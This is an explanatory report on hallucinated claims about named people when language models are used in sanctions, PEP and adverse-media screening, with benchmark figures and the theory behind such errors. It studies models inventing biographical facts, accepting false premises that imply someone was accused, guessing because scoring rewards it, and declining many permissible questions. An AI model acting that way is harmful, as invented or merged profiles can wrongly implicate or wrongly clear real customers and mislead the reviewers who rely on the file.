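# False claims by language models about real people in sanctions, PEP and due-diligence screening

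## What is compliance screening, and what are language models asked to do in it?

In compliance screening, banks and other firms check people and organisations against records of sanctions, public office and crime. A bank screens people who apply for accounts, rescreens existing customers as the records change, and screens many payments before sending them. It does this to avoid dealing with anyone a government has placed under sanctions, to learn which customers hold positions open to corruption, and to find published reports that connect customers with crime. Until recently, firms relied on software to compare names and staff to read the results. Some firms now give part of this work to language models, which are programs that answer questions and write prose after being trained on very large amounts of text. These models can produce fluent but false statements that a named person is a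 criminal, a politician or of no interest.

### One applicant, three checks

Anton Velichkin, an invented applicant, is a dental technician who wants to open an account at a bank in Chicago. He gives the bank his name, date of birth, address, nationality and occupation, and shows a passport.

The bank compares his name with sanctions lists. A sanctions list is an official list of people and organisations with whom a government or international body prohibits or restricts dealings. The best-known American one is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains. An entry can contain, according to OFAC, full and former names, aliases, nationalities, passport and tax numbers, a date and place of birth, and addresses. The list is finite, and for a human being the question has a definite answer: the applicant either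 is the person in the entry or is not. (Companies are less simple, because US rules also block some that appear on no list but belong to people who do.)

The search is essentially "the comparison of one string of text against another", according to the *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019) by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. Exact comparison would miss a name transliterated differently, so banks use fuzzy matching, which also accepts names close in spelling, pattern or sound. OFAC's public search tool, for instance, scores each result for similarity, using the name's sound and characters, with 100 for an exact match. Each firm decides how low a score should still count as a match. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a threshold, saying that every search has its own facts.

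If the bank's setting is loose enough to catch an entry for "Anton Velitchkin", the software raises an alert, which is a possible match between a customer and a list entry that someone has to check. An alert shows only that two pieces of text look alike. The Wolfsberg Group stresses that an alert is not in itself evidence of sanctions risk.

Next the bank asks whether Velichkin is a politically exposed person (PEP), meaning someone who holds or has held a prominent public function. The definition comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global anti-money-laundering standards. FATF's *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* (2013) gives as examples heads of state, senior politicians, senior judges and military officers, executives of state companies and important party officials. It excludes middle-ranking and junior officials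 but does not define where seniority begins, since that depends on a country's size and how its government is organised. A former official can still count as a PEP, because FATF sets no time limit and wants banks to assess how much influence the person retains.

Family members and close associates get the same treatment. FATF gives the example of a foreign PEP's infant son, who is not a PEP himself but whom a bank should treat as one for as long as the parent counts as one. If Velichkin's mother was a deputy minister abroad until last year, the bank may have to treat him, a dental technician, as a PEP even though no register of officials lists him.

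Deciding whether someone is a PEP therefore means applying a definition to the facts of their life, usually without an official list of names to consult. FATF does not advocate such lists because they go out of date quickly, are expensive to maintain, and omit relatives and associates. It prefers that countries publish lists of *positions*. Many banks use commercial databases of names, but FATF neither requires them nor considers them sufficient, and it warns against concluding that a client is not a PEP because a database lacks the name. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of banks, has complained that the lack of a globally accepted definition and the number of entries on PEP lists have weakened PEP screening. Identifying someone as a PEP does not accuse them of wrongdoing. FATF describes its PEP requirements as preventive and says that refusing a customer merely for being a PEP is contrary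 to its standard.

The last check is for adverse media, meaning published reports that link a person to crime or other misconduct. It has no list to search and no settled definition. The Wolfsberg Group's *Negative News Screening FAQs* (May 2022) recommend that each firm decide which offences to look for and at which stage: allegation, investigation, charge or conviction. Starting at the allegation stage produces more alerts, many of them about people whom no court has convicted. The material also keeps changing, because newspapers add to it daily and publishers alter or remove it. An article may identify its subject by little more than a name.

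In Velichkin's case a search turns up a 2019 report of an arrest. The bank now has three records in front of it, all invented for this example:

| | Applicant | Sanctions list entry | News report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Anton Velichkin | Anton Velitchkin | Anton Velichkin |
| Born | 14 March 1986, Riga | 1961, Minsk | not stated |
| Nationality | Latvian | Belarusian | not stated |
| Description | dental technician in Chicago | arms broker | arrested over hospital contracts |

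### From alert to decision

A first reviewer examines the sanctions alert. OFAC's guidance, updated on 9 September 2026, recommends comparing the full list entry with everything the firm knows about its customer, and gathering more documents if that is not enough. Here the birth dates are about 25 years apart and the nationalities differ, so the reviewer clears the alert, closing it after concluding that the customer is not the listed person.

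The arrest report is harder to resolve because the name matches exactly and there is no birth date to compare. It may concern a namesake, a different person with the same or nearly the same name. The reviewer escalates the alert to a more senior human reviewer, who might look for later coverage of the case, ask Velichkin where he was living in 2019, or check a court record. The Wolfsberg Group describes this tiered arrangement for adverse media, in which an initial level works through large volumes under agreed rules and specialists handle the cases the rules cannot settle. Some firms add a "four-eye review", in which a second person must approve the first one's decision even when the first has no doubts.

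Reviewing an adverse-media alert involves two separate judgments that are easily confused. The first is whether the article is about the customer, and the second is whether it is relevant. An article can be about the customer without counting against him, for example if he was the plaintiff. The Wolfsberg Group therefore distinguishes between discounting an alert as a "false positive" and discounting it as immaterial.

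The outcome depends on the check. If the applicant really is on the sanctions list, the bank must look up which rules apply, then freeze his property, refuse the business or, where a licence or exemption covers it, go ahead. It must report a blocked asset or rejected transaction to OFAC within ten business days. A foreign PEP can have an account, but senior management must approve it and the bank must examine the customer more closely. Adverse media has no fixed consequence, so the firm weighs the report against how much risk it is willing to take.

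The bank also has to make the identity decision alone. In older guidance, OFAC told firms that found several similarities to call a hotline. In the September 2026 version, OFAC says it does not confirm potential matches or false positives, and encourages firms to make their own risk-based decisions and keep complete records of how they reached them. This makes the text in the file more important, including any text that a language model wrote.

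### Why most alerts are false

Screening can produce two kinds of error. A false match means treating a customer as a listed or accused person when they are someone else. A missed match means failing to recognise a customer who is the listed person. Compliance staff also use "false positive" for any alert that concerns the wrong person, even if a reviewer clears it quickly and the customer never hears of it. In this report, such an alert becomes a false match only when somebody acts on it or records it as true.

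Many of the potential matches that a name search produces are false positives, as OFAC acknowledges. One reason is that there is little information to compare. In *More than a Technical Problem* (2025), OpenSanctions, which publishes a database of sanctioned people and officials, notes that a firm screening for sanctions may have only a name and perhaps a country, whereas birth dates and identity numbers are often available when two databases are merged. It adds that the rules require firms to investigate even partial or ambiguous matches.

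The other reason is that very few customers are really on a list. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom ten are listed. Its software finds all ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the rest. That makes about 10,000 false alerts and ten true ones, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever the base rate, the share of true matches in the population, is very low. A stricter filter would produce fewer false alerts, but it would also miss some listed people whose names reached the bank in another spelling. Banks have mostly kept the filter loose and had people read the alerts, and they would like to hand that reading to a machine.

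### Three jobs for a language model

"Using AI for screening" can mean quite different things, and a false claim looks different in each.

The simplest task is to ask the model who somebody is. An analyst types "Who is Anton Velichkin, and has he held public office?" and the model answers closed-book, from what it learned in training, without search or documents. A false answer may contain an invented term as deputy governor, with dates, or an invented fraud conviction. It may also state that there is no record of sanctions against a man who is on a list. The model's training data stops at some date, so its answers become outdated as office-holders change, which is the same objection FATF raises to printed lists of names. The next section covers how often models make false claims about named people in this way.

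A second use is to give the model two records and ask whether they describe the same person, which doesn't require it to recall anything from memory. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested models on the similarity of names and addresses. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (May 2026) describes a fuller version, which the organisation uses to find duplicates in its own database. One model proposes a verdict, another is told to look for reasons to distrust it, and a human reviews the pair if the two models disagree.

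The examples OpenSanctions published show how delicate the judgment is. Conventional software gave two records of Austrian municipal deputies a similarity score of 0.97, a near-certain match. The model correctly kept them apart because one deputy sat for the village of Schlins and the other for Schruns. Yet models also resisted the idea that a minister of defence could later become prime minister, on the ground that the jobs are very different. Both times, different posts were taken as evidence of different people, and only knowledge of how political careers run shows when that inference is sound. A false claim in this job is a wrong verdict, often with a plausible reason attached. It can merge two men, Velichkin and Velitchkin, into one, or split a single listed person into two and so clear him.

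The most open-ended task is to search the web and write a report on the customer. The model must find the sources, decide which of them concern the right person, and summarise them fairly. The typical false claim is a conflation, which combines facts about two or more people into an account of one. A report might say that Velichkin, "a medical professional, was arrested in 2019 over hospital contracts", when the two facts are about different people and the hospital connection makes the combination plausible. Other errors include reporting an arrest as a conviction, citing a source that does not support the sentence, and reporting no adverse findings after a poor search. This last risk predates language models. The Wolfsberg Group warned in its FAQs that search engines may push down the material a compliance officer needs and return different results to different users.

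Many of these errors are called hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements produced by a language model. Unsupported statements matter in compliance work even when they might be true, because they can fill a gap in the file that should have prompted a question to the client. In *When the AI Hallucinates, Who Pays?*, Osterrieder and Baals give the hypothetical example of a model that reads a wealthy client's papers and writes that the money was inherited, though no document mentions an inheritance. They prefer to define a hallucination by its consequence, as an output that would lead a reasonable compliance officer to a decision that accurate information would not have produced. This definition is useful for ranking errors by severity but poor for counting them, since the same false sentence would qualify at one bank and not at another with different rules.

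### How far firms have gone by 2026

Some compliance teams use language models on real alerts, though none of the published survey figures cited here measures this use separately. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026), a June article in *American Banker*, reports a claim by FNBO, a bank in Omaha, that AI agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering. (An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps, such as searches, with little supervision.) The claim does not cover how often the research is right. OpenSanctions reports that its customers use models to assess alerts, speed up customer checks and sort investigative leads, but that most compliance teams have yet to decide whether to adopt language models.

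The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, have surveyed firms about their use of AI of every kind. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and that foundation models, the class that includes language models, made up 17% of all uses. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the next survey, published on 26 October 2026, found that 86% of firms used AI. A firm counts towards that figure if it uses AI for any purpose, so the share using it for screening can be no higher.

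In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), fraud detection led the risk and compliance applications with 58%, followed by credit-risk modelling with 54%. This suggests that name screening, if respondents reported it separately, came lower. Osterrieder and Baals, citing an April 2025 survey by the Swiss supervisor FINMA, report that about half of supervised institutions were deploying or developing AI tools for compliance. This figure is second-hand and, again, does not single out language models.

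Speed constrains where the use of language models will grow first. Allen and Hatfield found them more than ten thousand times slower than conventional fuzzy matching. Because payments must be screened quickly, they propose leaving the easy comparisons to the older software and sending only uncertain ones to a language model. They suggest that banks may be able to rely on language models more extensively when opening accounts, which takes longer anyway.

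## What do models get wrong about named people, and how often?

A language model that answers without looking anything up may get nearly every fact about a person right, or it may invent much of their career. Published error rates for questions about people run from about 1% to 48%. Much of that spread comes from which model was tested and whether it could search the web. The rest comes from whether testers count wrong claims, wrong answers, or biographies with at least one mistake, which give very different error rates for the same model.

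### What the errors look like

The most obvious error is an invented detail. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH, a university in Stockholm, asked 33 models for his own biography, which he could check line by line from his own knowledge. GPT-4 gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981. Grok 4 credited him with an honour he does not hold, ACM Distinguished Scientist, and named the wrong doctoral supervisor. Five models each invented a different research group for him, with a believable acronym.

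Mistakes like these can affect sanctions screening, even if they look harmless in a biography. The reviewer in Velichkin's case relied on his date of birth and nationality to clear the sanctions alert. If those details had come from a model's memory and been wrong, the same reasoning could have cleared a man who was on the list.

Conflation, in which a model merges two people, is harder to find in published tests. Monperrus has no known namesakes. He counts this as an advantage, since every statement in a biography must then be meant for him, but it also means his test can't show how models handle shared names, which screening staff most need to know about. The closest error in his results is that two models credited him with GenProg, a software-repair tool built by other researchers working on similar problems. A shared name would presumably make such mistakes more likely. OpenAI does not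 report namesakes separately in its tests of facts about people, so its figures don't show how often models conflate them either.

In a reversed-role error, the model identifies the right person and event but gets the person's role wrong. For example, if Velichkin had been a witness in the hospital-contracts case, a model might describe him as the defendant. Neither Monperrus nor OpenAI scores this error separately, and questions about birth dates or spouses are unlikely to reveal it. Monperrus does record a similar but milder error, in which a DeepSeek model named him as an author of RepairThemAll, a tool that his former students wrote without him.

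A model can also accept a false premise in a question and answer as if it were true. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a question about how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet and small-press publisher. OpenAI's o3 answered that they had not affected it at all, because Benveniste died in 1990. It added that recently surfaced claims had done little to his posthumous reputation. A hurried reader would conclude that somebody had accused him of something. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, corrected the premise, and two of Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer.

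Compliance questions often contain a premise of this sort because an analyst working on an alert already suspects something. For example, "What was the outcome of the fraud case against Anton Velichkin?" presupposes a case. OpenAI tested its models on a broader version of this problem using AbstentionBench, which includes many questions a model should decline because they lack necessary information, rest on a mistake or have no answer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, states that the reasoning version of GPT-5 declined 53% of these questions, compared with 44% for o3.

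Finally, one model's answer to Monperrus was that no widely recognised figure of his name existed. He accepts this as true, since he does not consider himself a public figure, but classes it as a different kind of failure because the model gave no biography. In a customer file, this answer could easily be mistaken for a clean screening result.

### Answering more or declining more

Anyone who tests models on facts about people has to decide how to score "I don't know". The choice matters because a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions as well as by learning more.

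PersonQA, an earlier OpenAI test, consists of questions about publicly available facts about people. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported hallucination rates of 16% for the older model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. Although o3 is newer and generally stronger than o1, it invented facts about people roughly twice as often. But it also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. If both percentages are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor an invented answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. OpenAI attributed the results to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, but said the cause needed more research.

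o4-mini's accuracy did not compensate in the same way, since it got only 36% right. OpenAI had expected a smaller model to do worse because it knows less about the world and tends to hallucinate more. All three models are now old, but a bank that picks a small, cheap model to process many alerts should still check for this weakness.

OpenAI later ran its Person Hallucinations Test on its own models and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in an exchange where each company tested the other's models. The questions came from Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone can edit. OpenAI inserted a name into a stock prompt, such as a request for a biography or for the date in an encyclopedia's fact box. It compared the answer with Wikidata on points such as birth date, citizenship, spouses and doctoral adviser. The models had no search or other tools and could decline to answer. OpenAI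 counted a whole response as a hallucination if any detail was wrong.

In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models hallucinated very rarely, mainly because they declined so often, refusing up to 70% of the questions. The questions they did answer were often about well-known figures such as King Constantine II of Greece. Opus 4 responded that it had no reliable information about Sarah Fisher Ames, a nineteenth-century American sculptor whose bust of Lincoln stands in the US Capitol. OpenAI's o3 wrote several paragraphs about her, which the company presents as a correct answer.

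o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often. o3 also gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but more hallucinated ones too. OpenAI judged that GPT-4o, an older model not trained to reason at length before answering, did best overall, ahead of both companies' reasoning models.

Declining to answer is most useful when the model would have been wrong. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short and deliberately hard questions on many subjects, cast some doubt on whether the Claude models declined the right questions. They also declined far more often than o3 on this test, but the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for all three models. If the Claude models had mostly declined questions they would have got wrong, their ratio should have been higher, unless they would have been less accurate than o3 had they answered everything. The refusals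 still have some value for a bank, because a reviewer who sees a blank knows that the work remains to be done.

OpenAI designed the test and warns against using it as an exact comparison between the two companies. It also says that every model scored extremely well on these questions when it could browse the web, and that current models may do poorly without search because developers train them to rely on it. The results therefore apply to analysts who use a model without web search, which is poor practice but easy to do by mistake.

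### Counting claims instead of answers

A long biography with one wrong date fails the Person Hallucinations Test, just as a wholly fictitious one does. For GPT-5, OpenAI also counted individual claims. It took requests for biographies of notable people from FActScore, a public test, and had o3 list every relevant factual claim in each response. Other copies of o3, with web search, then marked the claims as true, false or unsure in batches of ten. OpenAI did the same with LongFact, a set of requests for detailed accounts of broad concepts or specific things, including people and places.

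OpenAI found errors in 3.7% of the claims that GPT-5's reasoning version made in biographies written without search, compared with 24.2% for o3. With search, the error rates were 1.0% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for o3.

| Share of claims that were wrong | Broad concepts, no search | Biographies, no search | Biographies, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 1.1% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 5.6% | not reported |
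| o3 | 5.9% | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 37.7% | 5.1% |

People were the hardest subject. Every model in the table made at least three times as many errors per claim in biographies as in accounts of concepts, and o4-mini made sixteen times as many. Search removed most of that difference. With search, o3's error rate was 4.5% for concepts and 5.7% for people. The older GPT-4o did much better than o3 without search, as it did on the Person Hallucinations Test.

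A file note about a customer contains many claims, so even a 3.7% error rate per claim can leave mistakes in most notes. If a short biography makes 20 claims, each with an independent 3.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.963^20, or 47%, so 53% of such biographies would contain at least one error. At 1.0% per claim the figure is 18%, and at o3's 24.2% it is above 99%. In practice, errors probably cluster in the biographies of obscure people, which would leave more biographies free of mistakes but make the faulty ones worse than the average suggests.

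These percentages are approximate because a model did the grading. A similar grader, which OpenAI used on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, agreed with human judges on 75% of claims. OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader caught more errors than the judges did. The difference between GPT-5 and o3 is much too large for grading errors to explain, but they might explain a difference as small as that between 1.0% and 1.5%.

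GPT-5's advantage also depends on the form of the question. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 40% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 46% for o3, a much smaller gap than the sixfold one in biographies. This is probably because a model writing a biography can leave out uncertain details, while a short question asks for one particular fact. An analyst who asks whether a man held public office in 2017 is asking a short question like those in SimpleQA, so the better biography results may not apply.

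### A subject who marks his own biographies

Wikidata can be wrong or incomplete, and a grader that checks claims on the web can only find information that is there. Monperrus avoided both problems by asking models about himself. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus", with randomness turned off where possible, and counted the incorrect facts in the reply.

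Thirteen of the 33 models made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and several smaller or older models. Among the least accurate were Grok 4, with nine errors, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, with at least ten. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 made two errors while GPT-5 made none, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro made four while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. However, each model answered only one question, once, so a difference of two errors could be chance.

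Monperrus counted errors per reply rather than per claim, which favours models that write little. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest reply and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, at eight times that length, and made the most. Some of the error-free scores may therefore reflect brevity more than knowledge. This isn't a problem for compliance officers as long as they don't mistake a short answer for a complete one.

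He also tried to automate the marking by giving models a list of the false statements he had already found. Gemini 3 Pro spotted 88% of those present in the biographies, and 99% of the matches it reported were correct. GPT-4o mini spotted 34%, and only a quarter of its reported matches were correct. Even the best model could recognise only errors already on the list, and no such list exists for a new customer.

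### Newer models and the AA-Omniscience test

Most of the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, has published more recent figures, but its questions cover professional knowledge in general, not named people. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. They gave the models no tools and told them to answer only if confident, since declining was better than being wrong. Each response counted as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

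From these counts the firm computes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and measures the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of declining. For example, if an invented Model A answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 4 wrong and declines 1, its hallucination rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%. If an invented Model B answers 50 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 45, its rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Model B's rate is one-eighth of Model A's, even though it gave one more false answer.

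Real models show the same pattern. In the first edition, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100. All the models had been told to decline when unsure, so a bank can't rely on a similar instruction in its own prompt alone to prevent wrong answers.

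A rate that ignores correct answers can mislead, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, per 100 questions. But a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first edition.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a new version of AA-Omniscience without the questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, and models answer each of them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 22 answers in 100 were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of answers that were wrong among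 those that were not correct, is therefore 22 out of 32, or roughly two-thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59 correct answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 95 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 4% |
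| Model B (invented) | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

(The figures for the two real models follow from rounded scores, so a row may not add up to exactly 100.)

The last column matters most to a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. On these questions, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers would have misled that reader, compared with one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Fable 5.1 would also have given about nine more correct answers per 100 questions, so an analyst who checks everything might prefer it. It looks like a worse choice where a reviewer copies the answer into a file without checking it.

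The lowest hallucination rate in the new version is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, so rates vary widely among recent models. They can also change quickly from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% on the earlier version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was four points higher. Developers can evidently make a model guess less often without lowering its accuracy, so a bank has reason to test the exact model it uses and to test again after an upgrade.

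### People with no public record

The tests about people all use people with some public information about them. The subjects of the Person Hallucinations Test have Wikidata entries, FActScore covers notable individuals, and OpenAI built PersonQA from publicly available facts. Monperrus is an academic with published papers and software, although he considers himself a stand-in for ordinary people because he is not widely known. None of these tests covers people like Velichkin, an invented dental technician who represents the many customers who may not appear anywhere in a model's training data.

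When a customer has no public record, the only correct closed-book answer is that the model does not know. Accuracy is therefore not a meaningful measure for these customers, and the number of false profiles depends mostly on how readily the model answers anyway. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the closest published measure of this, because it excludes questions the model gets right. If a bank asked about 1,000 such customers, a model that answered falsely 4% of the time would produce 40 fictitious profiles, and one that did so two-thirds of the time would produce about 670.

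Those numbers illustrate the stakes but are not a forecast. A model may guess at an exam question about contract law because it half remembers the answer. An unfamiliar name may be easier to recognise as unfamiliar, so models may decline to answer more often than on the exam. But a rare name can resemble a famous one, and an analyst's question may imply that there is something to find, either of which could lead a model to guess. The next section covers why models recognise their own ignorance only some of the time.

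Artificial Analysis describes its main set of tests, which includes AA-Omniscience, as primarily English. This is another gap, because many sanctions alerts concern names transliterated from Arabic, Russian or Chinese, and the best records of those people may be in the original language.

The biography tests also do not penalise omissions. OpenAI's claim-by-claim grading covers only the claims a model makes, and Monperrus counts only incorrect facts. A biography of a former deputy minister would score perfectly on both tests if it gave her birth date, education and family correctly but left out her office and her conviction for bribery. A bank that relied on it would miss that she was a PEP and had a criminal record.

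## Why do models invent facts about little-known people?

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and the resulting base model can continue any text plausibly. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces false statements about rarely mentioned facts even when the training text contains no errors. They argue that post-training fails to remove these false statements partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Their theory explains an invented birth date well, but it explains much less about how a model merges two people with the same name.

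### Facts that follow no pattern

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows rules that appear repeatedly in the training text. Birthdays follow no rule, so even a model that had learned the birthday of everyone else in Riga could only memorise Velichkin's or guess it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

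Kalai, the paper's first author, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since he was born in autumn.

A base model guesses because it imitates text that seldom leaves facts blank. Obituaries put a date after "was born on", so a good imitation does too. If the model has never seen the right date, it spreads its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. Pretraining also pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model can give each date a suitably low probability and still produce one, because it generates text by picking from the possible continuations.

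Kalai and colleagues relate a model's errors in writing to its errors on a yes-or-no test of whether statements are true. Half the test statements are true and half are random false ones, and the model counts as calling a statement "valid" if it gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus some corrections. A model that hasn't seen people's birthdays can't sort true dates from false ones, so it must make errors when it writes them.

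The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true, so correcting errors in the data would not solve the problem. It also holds when the text contains many "I don't know" answers. A model could avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating its training text, but such a model would predict language poorly.

### The bound from facts seen once

Alan Turing devised a method that can help estimate how many such facts the training text lacks. It uses the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, if 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%.

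*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, applied this idea to language models. The later work extends it to questions and to models that can decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the result in this form:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

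N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound holds with at least 99% probability if each question has a single right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and if users ask each question about as often as it comes up in training.

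Informally, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. It is tempting to apply this directly to 1,000 people of whom 200 appear once, but the formula divides by training examples, not people. Suppose the other 800 people's birthdays appear five times each. That makes 200 + 4,000 = 4,200 examples, and the once-seen share is 200/4,200, or 4.8%. The corrections then matter a great deal:

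| | 1,000 people | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Birthday appears once | 200 | 20 million |
| Birthday appears five times | 800 | 80 million |
| Training examples (N) | 4,200 | 420 million |
| Once-seen share (s) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Correction for number of wrong dates | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Correction for sample size | 131 points | 0.75 points |
| Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | none | about 3.5% |

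For 1,000 people, the formula guarantees nothing because the corrections are far larger than the share of facts seen only once. Even if there were 200 such facts among only 1,000 examples, giving the full 20%, the correction would be about 240 percentage points. The bound is useful only at the scale of real training data.

The number of these people, 200, indicates how often a question will concern someone the text left out. The model won't necessarily get the 200 themselves wrong, since it could memorise all of their birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes a simple procedure that memorises every fact it sees and guesses the rest. The procedure is calibrated and its error rate is close to the once-seen share, so no one could prove a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models in general.

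Even a correct bound on the error rate would be too optimistic for a bank, because the rate counts people in proportion to how often they come up, so celebrities dominate it. A bank's customers are mostly little-known people like Velichkin. A base model that names a birthday for someone it has never read about will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how many records appeared only once. As the once-seen share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. The once-seen share alone would suggest a rise twice as large, but calibration also got worse, which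 the formula allows for. They found the same positive relationship in language models further trained on biographies.

In experiments, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately worsens the model's calibration, cut false statements by up to 40%. This fits the theory that only a badly calibrated model can avoid these errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

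### Why later training leaves guesses in place

Many assistants still guess when they could learn to decline, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

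OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its small models on SimpleQA, the set of short, hard questions from the previous section:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 76% | 54% |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the questions and still got more than half of the rest wrong (last row, calculated from the others). A compliance analyst would be better off with gpt-5-thinking-mini but could not safely rely on either model's answers.

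In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. The other three models showed the same trade-off. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected this change because it reduced the number of right answers, even though it removed two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

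This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it doesn't show how much guessing they cause, since developers also measure hallucination directly and train models to decline to answer. The section on when a model should abstain also covers scoring rules that penalise wrong answers.

### A signal for familiar names

A model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer to decline at the right moments. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a sign in three small open models (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2). They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity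 into many simpler components, to look for components that distinguished known names from unknown ones.

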